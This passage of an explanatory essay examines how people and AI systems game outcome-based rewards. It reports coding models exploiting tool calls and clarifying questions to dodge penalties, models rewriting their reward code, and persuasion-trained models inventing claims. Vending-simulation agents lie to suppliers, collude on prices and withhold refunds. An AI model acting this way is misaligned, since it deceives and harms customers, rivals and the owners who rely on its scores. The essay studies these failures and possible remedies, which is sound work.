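The study is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the setting was favourable. The requirement was clear-cut, nobody spent their own money, and the result was known as soon as the person had chosen. A simulated outcome is also still a proxy, so the simulator's accuracy matters more than Liang and colleagues suggest. They argue that it needn't be accurate because its mistakes don't depend on what the adviser says, which leaves the adviser no incentive to distort them. But if the simulator overrates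 one brand, training can still teach the adviser to steer shoppers to that brand, even though the adviser can't make the error any bigger.

### Does training on the final result give better results?

In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to direct an automated research agent. After each investigation, the model chose what the agent should investigate next or whether to stop. Proxy feedback rewarded any improvement in the agent's best score so far on a test the agent could use while working. Gold feedback, given once at the end, was 1 if the final submission met a success criterion on a hidden evaluation and 0 otherwise. The researchers judged every trained system by the hidden evaluation.

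They used three of their training methods with both kinds of feedback. The table shows the number of tasks each method solved or, for network design, its wins over the untrained system. The methods are always listed in the same order.

| Tasks | Untrained | Trained on gold feedback | Trained on proxy feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas that fit data | 50 | 55, 58, 65 | 55, 59, 60 |
| Discovering physical laws | 8 | 9, 9, 6 | 6, 8, 10 |
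| Designing neural networks | – | 49, 43, 49 | 49, 53, 58 |
| Working out causal networks | 76 | 79, 82, 56 | 63, 76, 48 |

Gold feedback did better in six of the twelve matched comparisons, proxy feedback did better in four, and two were ties. With about a hundred tasks in each set, chance alone can easily change a count by five, so most of these differences mean little. The clearest patterns were on causal networks, where gold feedback did better in all three comparisons, and on network design, where it did better in none.

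The gold evaluation is itself a test, though the agent never sees it while it works, so neither kind of feedback is a real-world outcome. The gold signal also carries much less information, at one yes or no per project, so it can teach a system less even if it is harder to game. Samanta and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well training would work with a proxy that was systematically misaligned with the final evaluation. An outcome signal should have its biggest advantage in that case.

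### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains some of its models on how its customers respond to them. One of these models, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

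$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, which matters because a model could otherwise score well by offering nothing except closing brackets.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise used the editor as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and saw far fewer that they didn't want.

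In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it again, all in about five hours. They consider reward hacking a bigger risk here than in a simulated environment, because the model can learn to exploit every part of the system that collects and converts the data. But they also think hacking is "harder for the model to get away with", because real users are trying to get work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

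They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking puts in doubt whether the reward does capture what users want.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The first two measures are also early proxies, because users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and code that survives that hour can still fail a month later. The count of dissatisfied messages also misses users who give up and close the editor without sending one.

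Cursor found two exploits while training Composer. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do this deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

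Both exploits avoided the score for a failure rather than faking a success, and they worked for the same reason that Tab learns to suggest nothing when an edit is unlikely to please the user. If an edit has a 20% chance of pleasing the user, Tab's simplified reward averages −0.05 for making it and 0 for doing nothing. Tab's users are glad to see nothing at those odds because they hadn't asked for anything, whereas Composer's users had asked for work.

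The two exploits at Cursor only partly support the claim that gaming is harder to get away with in real-world use. The company found both and could fix them quickly. But users who ran into a broken tool request couldn't lower the score, because Cursor had discarded their example. The company's monitoring caught the problem with clarifying questions, and a simulated environment can have monitoring too.

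### Conditions the argument needs

Every decision needs a score, including decisions to do nothing. If the online shop measures profit only among customers who received an email, its system can score well by emailing only people who were about to buy anyway, so the shop must also count the customers who received no email.

For an outcome to resist gaming, faking it must also remain harder than achieving it. Honest improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, while a trick takes the same effort as before, so an owner who checked for gaming in the first month has reason to check again when progress slows.

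Real-world outcomes are harder to game only if the people who lose out can tell, and their reaction affects the score in time. A shop's customers notice a missing discount within days, but they may take two years to notice that a subscription has been renewing itself. A score based on one year's profit would count those renewals as a success. If the loss falls on somebody who isn't a customer, it may never appear in the shop's accounts.

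The system must also be unable to tamper with the record, and the outcome must cover what the owners care about, including any harm done in achieving it.

The shop comes close to meeting these conditions if its system only writes emails and the shop compares profit across randomly chosen groups of customers, one of which gets no emails. If the system can also issue refunds, set renewal terms and decide which customers to include in the comparison, the shop meets very few of them, even though the score is still called profit.

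## How do people and organisations game outcome measures?

Surgeons, job-training centres, hospitals and schools have worked under outcome scores for decades. Researchers have studied how these groups raise their scores without doing better work, by picking easier cases, measuring at a favourable moment, relabelling bad results or altering the record.

### Choosing easy cases

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states used risk adjustment, which accounts for how ill a hospital's patients were before surgery. Without it, hospitals that took the sickest patients would have looked the worst.

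Risk adjustment can only use recorded data, and surgeons often know more about a patient than the records show. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes although one has a far more severe case, which gives a surgeon a reason to turn that patient away. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two further reasons to turn sick patients away. Weak surgeons look almost as good as strong ones when they treat healthy patients, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation even if the adjustment is right on average.

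Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance and can decline a patient, but hospitals generally treat anyone who arrives with a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed both groups of patients from 1987 to 1994, using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They judged how ill patients had been by their hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year.

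After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, while heart-attack patients were no less ill. The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about 1.2 percentage points (standard error 0.28), similar to the falls that earlier studies credited to better care. Among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals couldn't select, the death rate rose by 0.45 percentage points, though that estimate is uncertain (standard error 0.32).

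The clearest harm was to patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, against a typical rate of 9.4%. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were worse off overall, but their data cover only the first few years, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

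Risk adjustment was in place throughout but didn't prevent any of this. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has the illness instead of everyone who has the operation, so that turning a patient away no longer removes them from the score. They found no robust sign of selection in California and Wisconsin, which reported by illness. This is weak support for the remedy, because those states used cruder data and their reports may have had little influence.

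The federal job-training programme that Congress set up in 1982 offered a similar temptation. More than 620 local centres decided whom to train, and centres that met targets received larger budgets. One important target was the share of trainees who had a job when they left. The programme's aim was to raise earnings, so its benefit to a person was

$$\Delta = Y_1 - Y_0$$

where $Y_1$ is what they earn with training and $Y_0$ is what they would have earned without it. The measures counted only $Y_1$. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding work without training and 85% with it, while another would go from 20% to 50%. The second gains six times as much, but the first does more for the centre's score. The government adjusted its targets for local unemployment and trainees' characteristics, which reduced the problem without removing it.

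Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, estimated the benefit of training from an experiment in which 16 centres admitted some accepted applicants at random and turned the rest away for 18 months. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups, by characteristics such as age, schooling and recent work, and checked whether groups with better short-run results had gained more from training. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving went with $578 less benefit over the next 18 months (standard error $304). Job-holding predicted men's gains somewhat better. One reason short-run results can mislead, according to a companion chapter (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011), is that a programme that encourages people to go back to school lowers their earnings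 at first and raises them later.

Picking applicants who were likely to find work nevertheless seems to have wasted little money. Heckman and colleagues estimated the benefit of training at each level of earnings, assuming that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings. For women, the benefit was close to $800 over 18 months from the 20th to the 90th percentile, and zero for the lowest fifth, who earned nothing with or without training. A centre that favoured stronger applicants was therefore not passing over people who would have gained much more. The subgroup estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss or gain from this selection. Selection does the most damage when the hard cases benefit most, as some doctors believe is true of bypass surgery.

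Software that can choose its cases can do the same. A customer-support system that decides when to call in a human can raise its success rate by handing over everyone with a difficult problem. Like the surgeon, it has more information than those judging it, because it reads the whole conversation while the owner adjusts for a few recorded fields. It has no reputation to protect, so it lacks that motive unless the owner punishes a single bad week severely. Unlike health departments, the owner can correct for this selection by comparing randomly assigned groups, as with the discount emails, and still counting customers the system hands over as part of its group.

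### Choosing when to measure

Before 1982, training centres could decide when a trainee had officially left. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres kept some trainees enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with a programme, because unemployed trainees counted as failures only once they had officially left. Under the new programme, the Department of Labor made centres remove anyone who had received no training services for 90 days.

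Centres could still choose when to record each trainee within the 90 days. They immediately recorded trainees who had a job, before the job could end, and waited to record the others until they found work or the time ran out. This raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, according to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011).

The end of the year offered another opportunity. Suppose a centre has recorded $N$ leavers, $N_e$ of them employed, and needs an employment rate of $S$ to earn its bonus. It also has some unemployed trainees whose 90 days haven't run out. The number of them it can record without losing the bonus is

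$$n = \frac{N_e}{S} - N$$

If the standard is 64% and 66 of the 100 leavers recorded so far have jobs, the centre can record three more who are unemployed, still meet the standard, and keep the rest for next year. If only 60 have jobs, the centre has already lost the bonus, so it does best to record all its remaining unemployed trainees now, so that they don't count against next year's results. Centres behaved in roughly this way, recording unemployed trainees as leavers sooner when the centre was far above or far below the standard.

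Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that manipulating dates hurt the programme's real goal and was not just harmless bookkeeping. Centres that did it more raised their trainees' earnings less, and centres were more likely to cut training short in June, when the programme year ended. The first finding could also mean that weak centres had more reason to manipulate dates, but the June pattern is harder to explain that way.

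In 1990 the department moved to measures taken over the three months after a trainee left. In Courty and Marschke's survey of centres, nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said staff had begun monitoring trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes in that period, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All of them stopped contact after that. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but much of the effort had just moved three months later.

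A longer window makes the exact date matter less. A stronger remedy is to stop the centre from controlling the date, either by counting from enrolment or by checking each trainee on a randomly drawn day. Under the 1990 reform, the three months still began when the centre declared that someone had left. Counting from enrolment penalises long courses. Drawing a random date from a period of several years would avoid most of that problem, but the results would take longer to arrive.

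A support system that decides when to close a case can also time its results. It could close a ticket as soon as the customer says thank you, and leave angry customers' tickets open until they stop writing. It is less likely to learn the year-end trick, which requires knowing how close it is to a target and carrying cases over from one period to the next. A system that manages a queue for months can do both, but one that handles each conversation separately can't do either.

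### Relabelling the result

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The penalty first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A return counts only if the hospital formally admits the patient, so hospitals can lower their count by keeping returning patients overnight "under observation", which officially makes them outpatients. Hospitals can also record more illnesses during the first stay. Risk adjustment then predicts more readmissions, which makes the actual number look better by comparison.

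Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues defended the programme in 2016. For the penalised conditions, readmissions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. Even if every additional observation stay had replaced a readmission, that would explain only 2.1 points of the 3.7-point fall in readmissions. They found no significant link within hospitals between the growth in observation stays and the fall in readmissions.

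Two 2019 studies suggested that the improvement was smaller than it had looked. Wadhera and colleagues counted every return to hospital between 2012 and 2015 and found that the total had risen slightly, because growth in emergency visits and observation stays outweighed the fall in readmissions. Ody, Msall and colleagues examined the effect of a new electronic claims format, introduced around the time the programme began, that let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Adjusting for this change removed 48% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the penalised conditions. After they also corrected for different starting rates, those conditions had improved no more than the comparison groups. They concluded that the penalty had either had no effect or produced a general fall in readmissions about half as large as earlier estimates.

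The coding finding doesn't prove gaming, because hospitals that filled in the new boxes honestly would have produced the same apparent improvement. An owner who sees a score jump should therefore check whether a form changed that month. Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the penalty and found that the penalty did reduce readmissions, partly through better care and partly because hospitals became choosier about which returning patients to admit. The penalty probably did some good, though much less than the first figures suggested.

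The remedy for relabelling is to count a broader event that covers all the labels. Medicare has developed such a measure, which adds up the days patients spend in emergency departments, under observation and readmitted. But Medicare introduced it for public reporting, not for the penalty, so it doesn't show how hospitals would behave if money depended on it. They might, for instance, discourage patients from coming back at all.

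Software that assigns the category of an outcome can also relabel it. If the online shop counts refunds against its system, and the system can offer store credit instead, credit will replace refunds whether or not customers are happier. Vendors who charge for each "resolved" support case can also relabel cases through how they define "resolved". To detect relabelling, an owner can count any further complaint about the same order, however the system categorised the first one.

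### Altering the record

A hospital that keeps a patient under observation is using a real category, and a reviewer can dispute whether it fits the patient. Measurement tampering goes further by falsifying the record.

How much tampering a target provokes depends on how quickly honest progress gets harder. Suppose a teacher has to raise a class's score by $T$ points. The cost of each further honest point rises in proportion to the points already gained, so that at $a$ points it is $ca$, whereas faking a point always costs $f$, including the risk of getting caught. The teacher teaches until the two costs are equal, at

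$$a = \frac{f}{c}$$

and fakes the remaining $T - f/c$ points. With $c = 2$ and $f = 10$, the class really gains five points. If the school sets a target of 8, the teacher fakes 3 points, and if it raises the target to 12, the teacher fakes 7. The higher target produces no extra learning.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools. Their method combines unexpected jumps in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its answer sheets. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* explains these patterns. A teacher altering sheets in a hurry leaves the same block of answers on many of them, or leaves pupils with easy questions wrong and hard ones right. Faked gains also disappear the following year, whereas real learning tends to last.

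Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. According to Chicago Booth, the response was strongest in the lowest-performing classrooms, as the model above predicts if honest gains were hardest to achieve there. The estimate is a minimum because careful cheats leave little trace when they change a few answers on different questions for each pupil.

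In spring 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited the two economists to work with the district, which retested selected classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, but classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns largely kept those gains. The district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. The method worked because the district could use it to choose which classes to retest, at far less cost than retesting every class in the city, and because the people who gave the second test had no stake in its result.

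*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduced similar tests for AI, using four sets of text examples with several measurements attached to each example. In one set, short programs control a vault, and sensors report whether a diamond is still inside. A detector has to distinguish cases where the diamond is there from cases where the program has made all the sensors report it falsely. The detector's training data includes no correct labels for cases of tampering, because an owner would not have them either. Several techniques beat simple baselines on most of the sets, but none did as well as a detector trained with correct labels.

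Those examples were constructed, and no system had learned to tamper in order to earn a reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to do this. They trained models on a series of tasks with gameable scores, starting with ones that rewarded flattery, and then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful did not do so in any of 100,000 trials.

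Tampering carries over to software more directly than any of the other methods, because many systems write the logs that their owners use to score them. An owner who can't deny the system write access to those logs, or score it on records that someone else keeps, can audit a random sample. If a share $p$ of the records is false, the chance that a sample of $m$ contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

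At the rate of cheating in Chicago, about 5%, a random sample of 60 records has a 95% chance of including at least one false one. At the rate in Denison and colleagues' experiment, the same chance requires a sample of about 2,200. To recognise a false record, the auditor also needs a second source that the system can't reach. An owner who then trains the system on the audit's findings may teach it to tamper less visibly.

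## What do AI systems do when they are rewarded for real outcomes?

Suppose the online shop's system falsely tells customers that a rival's kettles are unsafe. Customers believe it and buy the shop's kettles instead. They like the kettles, return none and come back the next year. The shop's profit rises, and its accounts record the rise correctly. The rival bears the loss, which is not included in the shop's score.

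The remedies for faked results don't help when a shop's system earns real profit by sending false messages that hurt a rival. Auditors would find the accounts in order, the gain would last through a longer wait, and a randomly chosen comparison group would confirm that the messages caused it. Suppose $x$ thousand false messages cost the rival $6x$ thousand dollars and earn the shop $4x - \frac{1}{2}x^2$ thousand, with later messages earning less because the first ones persuade the most customers. A system scored on profit sends 4,000 messages, which earns the shop \$8,000 and costs the rival \$24,000. Measuring profit more precisely would only make the system choose the same 4,000 messages more reliably.

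Economists call a harm to outsiders an externality. Measuring outcomes over a longer period captures only the harm that eventually affects the owner, such as refunds.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the two messages and picked one.

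One training method kept the message that most of the audience preferred and made the model more likely to write it. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. For a source text $a$, a winning message $m_y$ and comments $t_1, \dots, t_{20}$, text feedback minimises

$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Neither term refers to whether the message is true.

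El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on new material and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.93 points means the trained model won 55.93% of the contests.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of harmful content | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
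| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content under both training methods, and the harmful share rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some of the changes were small inventions. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

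The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The increases in misrepresentation are also relative to low starting rates. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14.0% rise was 0.32 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.45 points across three repeated measurements of the untrained model. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while hardly selling any better, so competitive success can't fully explain the increase in misrepresentation.

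The main limitation is that the audience was simulated. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation rose again by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Harmful behaviour increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons.

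El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the persuasive gains carry over to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused them. The participants also didn't buy the product or learn what it was made of. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

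### Running a vending machine for profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, first asked whether a model could keep a simple business going. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), models operated a simulated vending machine, and their performance often got worse over long runs. Current models can keep the business going for a full simulated year, so the test now also shows how they make money.

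In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with \$500, looks for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The prompt makes profit and the bank balance the primary goal, and tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. The models aren't trained on this score, so the test shows how finished models act when told that only money counts.

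An "arena" version puts several models' machines at the same location and scores each model separately. Its prompt can also put more pressure on the models. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the arena prompt for that model threatened to shut down agents that earned too little.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the models of September 2026 behaved. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model then, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. The balances below are averages over the solo runs. The last column also covers conduct in the arena.

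| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | \$15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | \$14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | \$11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | \$10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
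| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | \$9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier \$1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of \$1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid \$1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the actual prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. These lies lowered the model's costs, and its bank balance correctly recorded the saving.

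Customers also lost money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid only \$8.54 in refunds across six arena runs. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, Opus 5 never lied to customers directly but deliberately ignored requests from people who were owed money.

The same article describes an arena round with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below \$2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost them \$1.50. Once the others had agreed, it dropped its own price to \$2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the \$2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification. Opus was no more reliable, and broke 11 such agreements across all its runs.

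Whether misconduct increases earnings overall is harder to tell. The best scorer in the table never lied. In an earlier round, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, GPT-5.5 won by charging less, and Andon's founder called its conduct "basically clean". Results for Claude models suggest the opposite. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this version deceived less than earlier ones and also earned less, and Opus 5.5, which no longer formed cartels, earned less than Opus 5. But these models differ in many ways besides honesty, and the averages are uncertain because each model had only five or six runs. A fair test would run the same model with and without the ability to deceive.

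The models also knew that they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers treated the results more as observations than as a firm basis for comparing models. A model may lie more freely if it thinks it is in a game, or behave better because it suspects a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of a paper about the benchmark. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its conduct in the simulation is weak evidence of what it would do in a shop it believed to be real.

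Testing AI models on real businesses would avoid this problem. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent businesses and run them for actual profit. The 15 businesses it lists had made 12 sales in total, and all had lost money. These are far too few sales to show which methods real profit would reward.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The models in the arena sent each other messages about prices, but pricing software can keep prices high without exchanging any. That makes the harm harder to detect and prosecute, since cartel law generally requires an agreement.

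Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had two simulated sellers set prices over and over, each using Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error. The software keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,p)$ for each price $p$ it could charge in each situation $s$, where the situation is the pair of prices from the last round. After earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates the entry:

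$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the software learns and $\delta$ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The sellers started with mostly random prices and gradually settled on those that had earned the most. The rule contains no reference to a rival and no instruction to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers achieved:

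$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is average profit, $\pi^N$ is profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ is what the sellers would earn if they acted as one monopoly. In most settings $\Delta$ lay between 70% and 90%. It fell with three or four sellers but stayed well above zero.

The pricing programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both returned to the old price over the next few rounds. Suppose each program earns \$10 a day at the high price, while undercutting earns \$14 on the first day and then \$6 a day during a two-day price war. Undercutting earns \$26 over three days instead of \$30, so a program whose objective includes future profit learns to keep its price high.

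Several economists doubt that we can learn much about real markets from these simulations. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 97 years to complete 850,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices depend heavily on the software's design, and are much closer to competitive levels if the program also learns from the prices it didn't charge. Abada and Lambin argued that prices can end up high because the programs explore too little and get stuck at a profitable price before they learn that undercutting pays.

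That last explanation matters for choosing a remedy, but it makes little difference to customers, who pay the high price whether the software has learned to punish or has stopped experimenting.

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses these reports to study pricing software in a real market. The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Stations that chose to adopt the software may differ from the rest, so the researchers used adoption by a station's brand as a whole to isolate the software's effect.

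Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear. This pattern fits software that gradually learns not to undercut competitors. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, it should also have helped stations that had no competitors or that adopted it alone. Still, the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and couldn't examine how it worked. If both stations bought it from the same vendor, the vendor's design could have produced the high prices without any learning between rivals.

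*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes the practical concerns that earlier pricing programs need long training and that competitors may exploit them. Language models remove the first concern, because they start with a general knowledge of business and need no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told such models to set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers, and the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level.

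Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt affected prices. In the first version of the study, prices were higher when the prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability than when it mentioned that a lower price usually leads to more sales. Fish and colleagues analysed the models' behaviour and traced part of the effect to a concern about starting a price war. An owner could therefore raise prices, perhaps unintentionally, with a sentence that looks like ordinary business advice.

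Models can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several goods to sell specialized in different goods, so each faced less competition in its own. A later reply, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that high prices were harder to sustain when the models differed in patience or access to data, or when more of them competed. Real markets usually have such differences, so experiments with two identical models probably overstate the danger of collusion, though the German duopolies suggest that some danger remains.

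### What limits harmful means?

An owner can forbid certain means, but written instructions alone have a poor record of preventing them. El and Zou's models misrepresented products despite instructions to stay truthful. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but according to TechRepublic it later moved towards similar arrangements.

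A developer can also change how a model tends to behave. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, a clear change from Opus 5. But it still made up suppliers' prices, so success against one kind of misconduct is weak evidence of success against others.

Rules built into the software are firmer because they don't rely on the model choosing to follow them. The online shop's software could insert supplier prices from the shop's invoices and prevent the system from quoting any others. OpenAI's service applied this kind of rule when it rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. Such rules have to match the way the harm arises. Blocking messages between rivals would have stopped the cartels in the arena, but not Calvano and colleagues' programs, which never exchanged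 messages.

A marketplace operator can also change which prices are most profitable for sellers. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) simulated a platform that showed sellers to more customers when they cut their prices. This could lower the prices set by Q-learning programs, though the platform sometimes had to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

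Another approach is to charge the system for the losses it causes. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such harms in 1920. If the shop's system loses an average of $t$ dollars of score for each false message about the kettles, it sends $4 - t$ thousand of them. The charge for each discovered message must be higher when discovery is less likely. If the rival discovers one false message in ten and recovers its \$6 loss, the average charge is only 60 cents per message sent, and the system still sends 3,400. At that rate of discovery, stopping the messages altogether requires a penalty of \$40 for each one discovered.

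An owner who can inspect the system's work can penalise harmful acts directly. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, using text adventure games whose scenes were labelled for harmful acts. Agents trained only to earn points tended to do more harm. When a second model recognised harmful actions and made them less attractive to the agent, the agent did less harm but earned fewer points.

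This method's weak point is the detector, which is itself a proxy. In El and Zou's check against human judgement, GPT-4o detected eight of ten misleading sales pitches. A system trained to avoid the detector's penalties could learn to write pitches like the two GPT-4o missed.

Human review can catch what a detector misses, if the reviewer has the right records. Opus 5.5's email about \$1.00 sodas looks like ordinary haggling unless the reviewer also sees the invoice for \$1.35, which shows that the email was a lie. Review also has to have consequences. The simulated management in the arena accepted complaints but, Inc. Russia reports, never intervened, so we can't tell from those games how much a working complaints process would have prevented. The shop could check a random sample of its system's claims against its own invoices and suspend the system when a claim turns out to be false.

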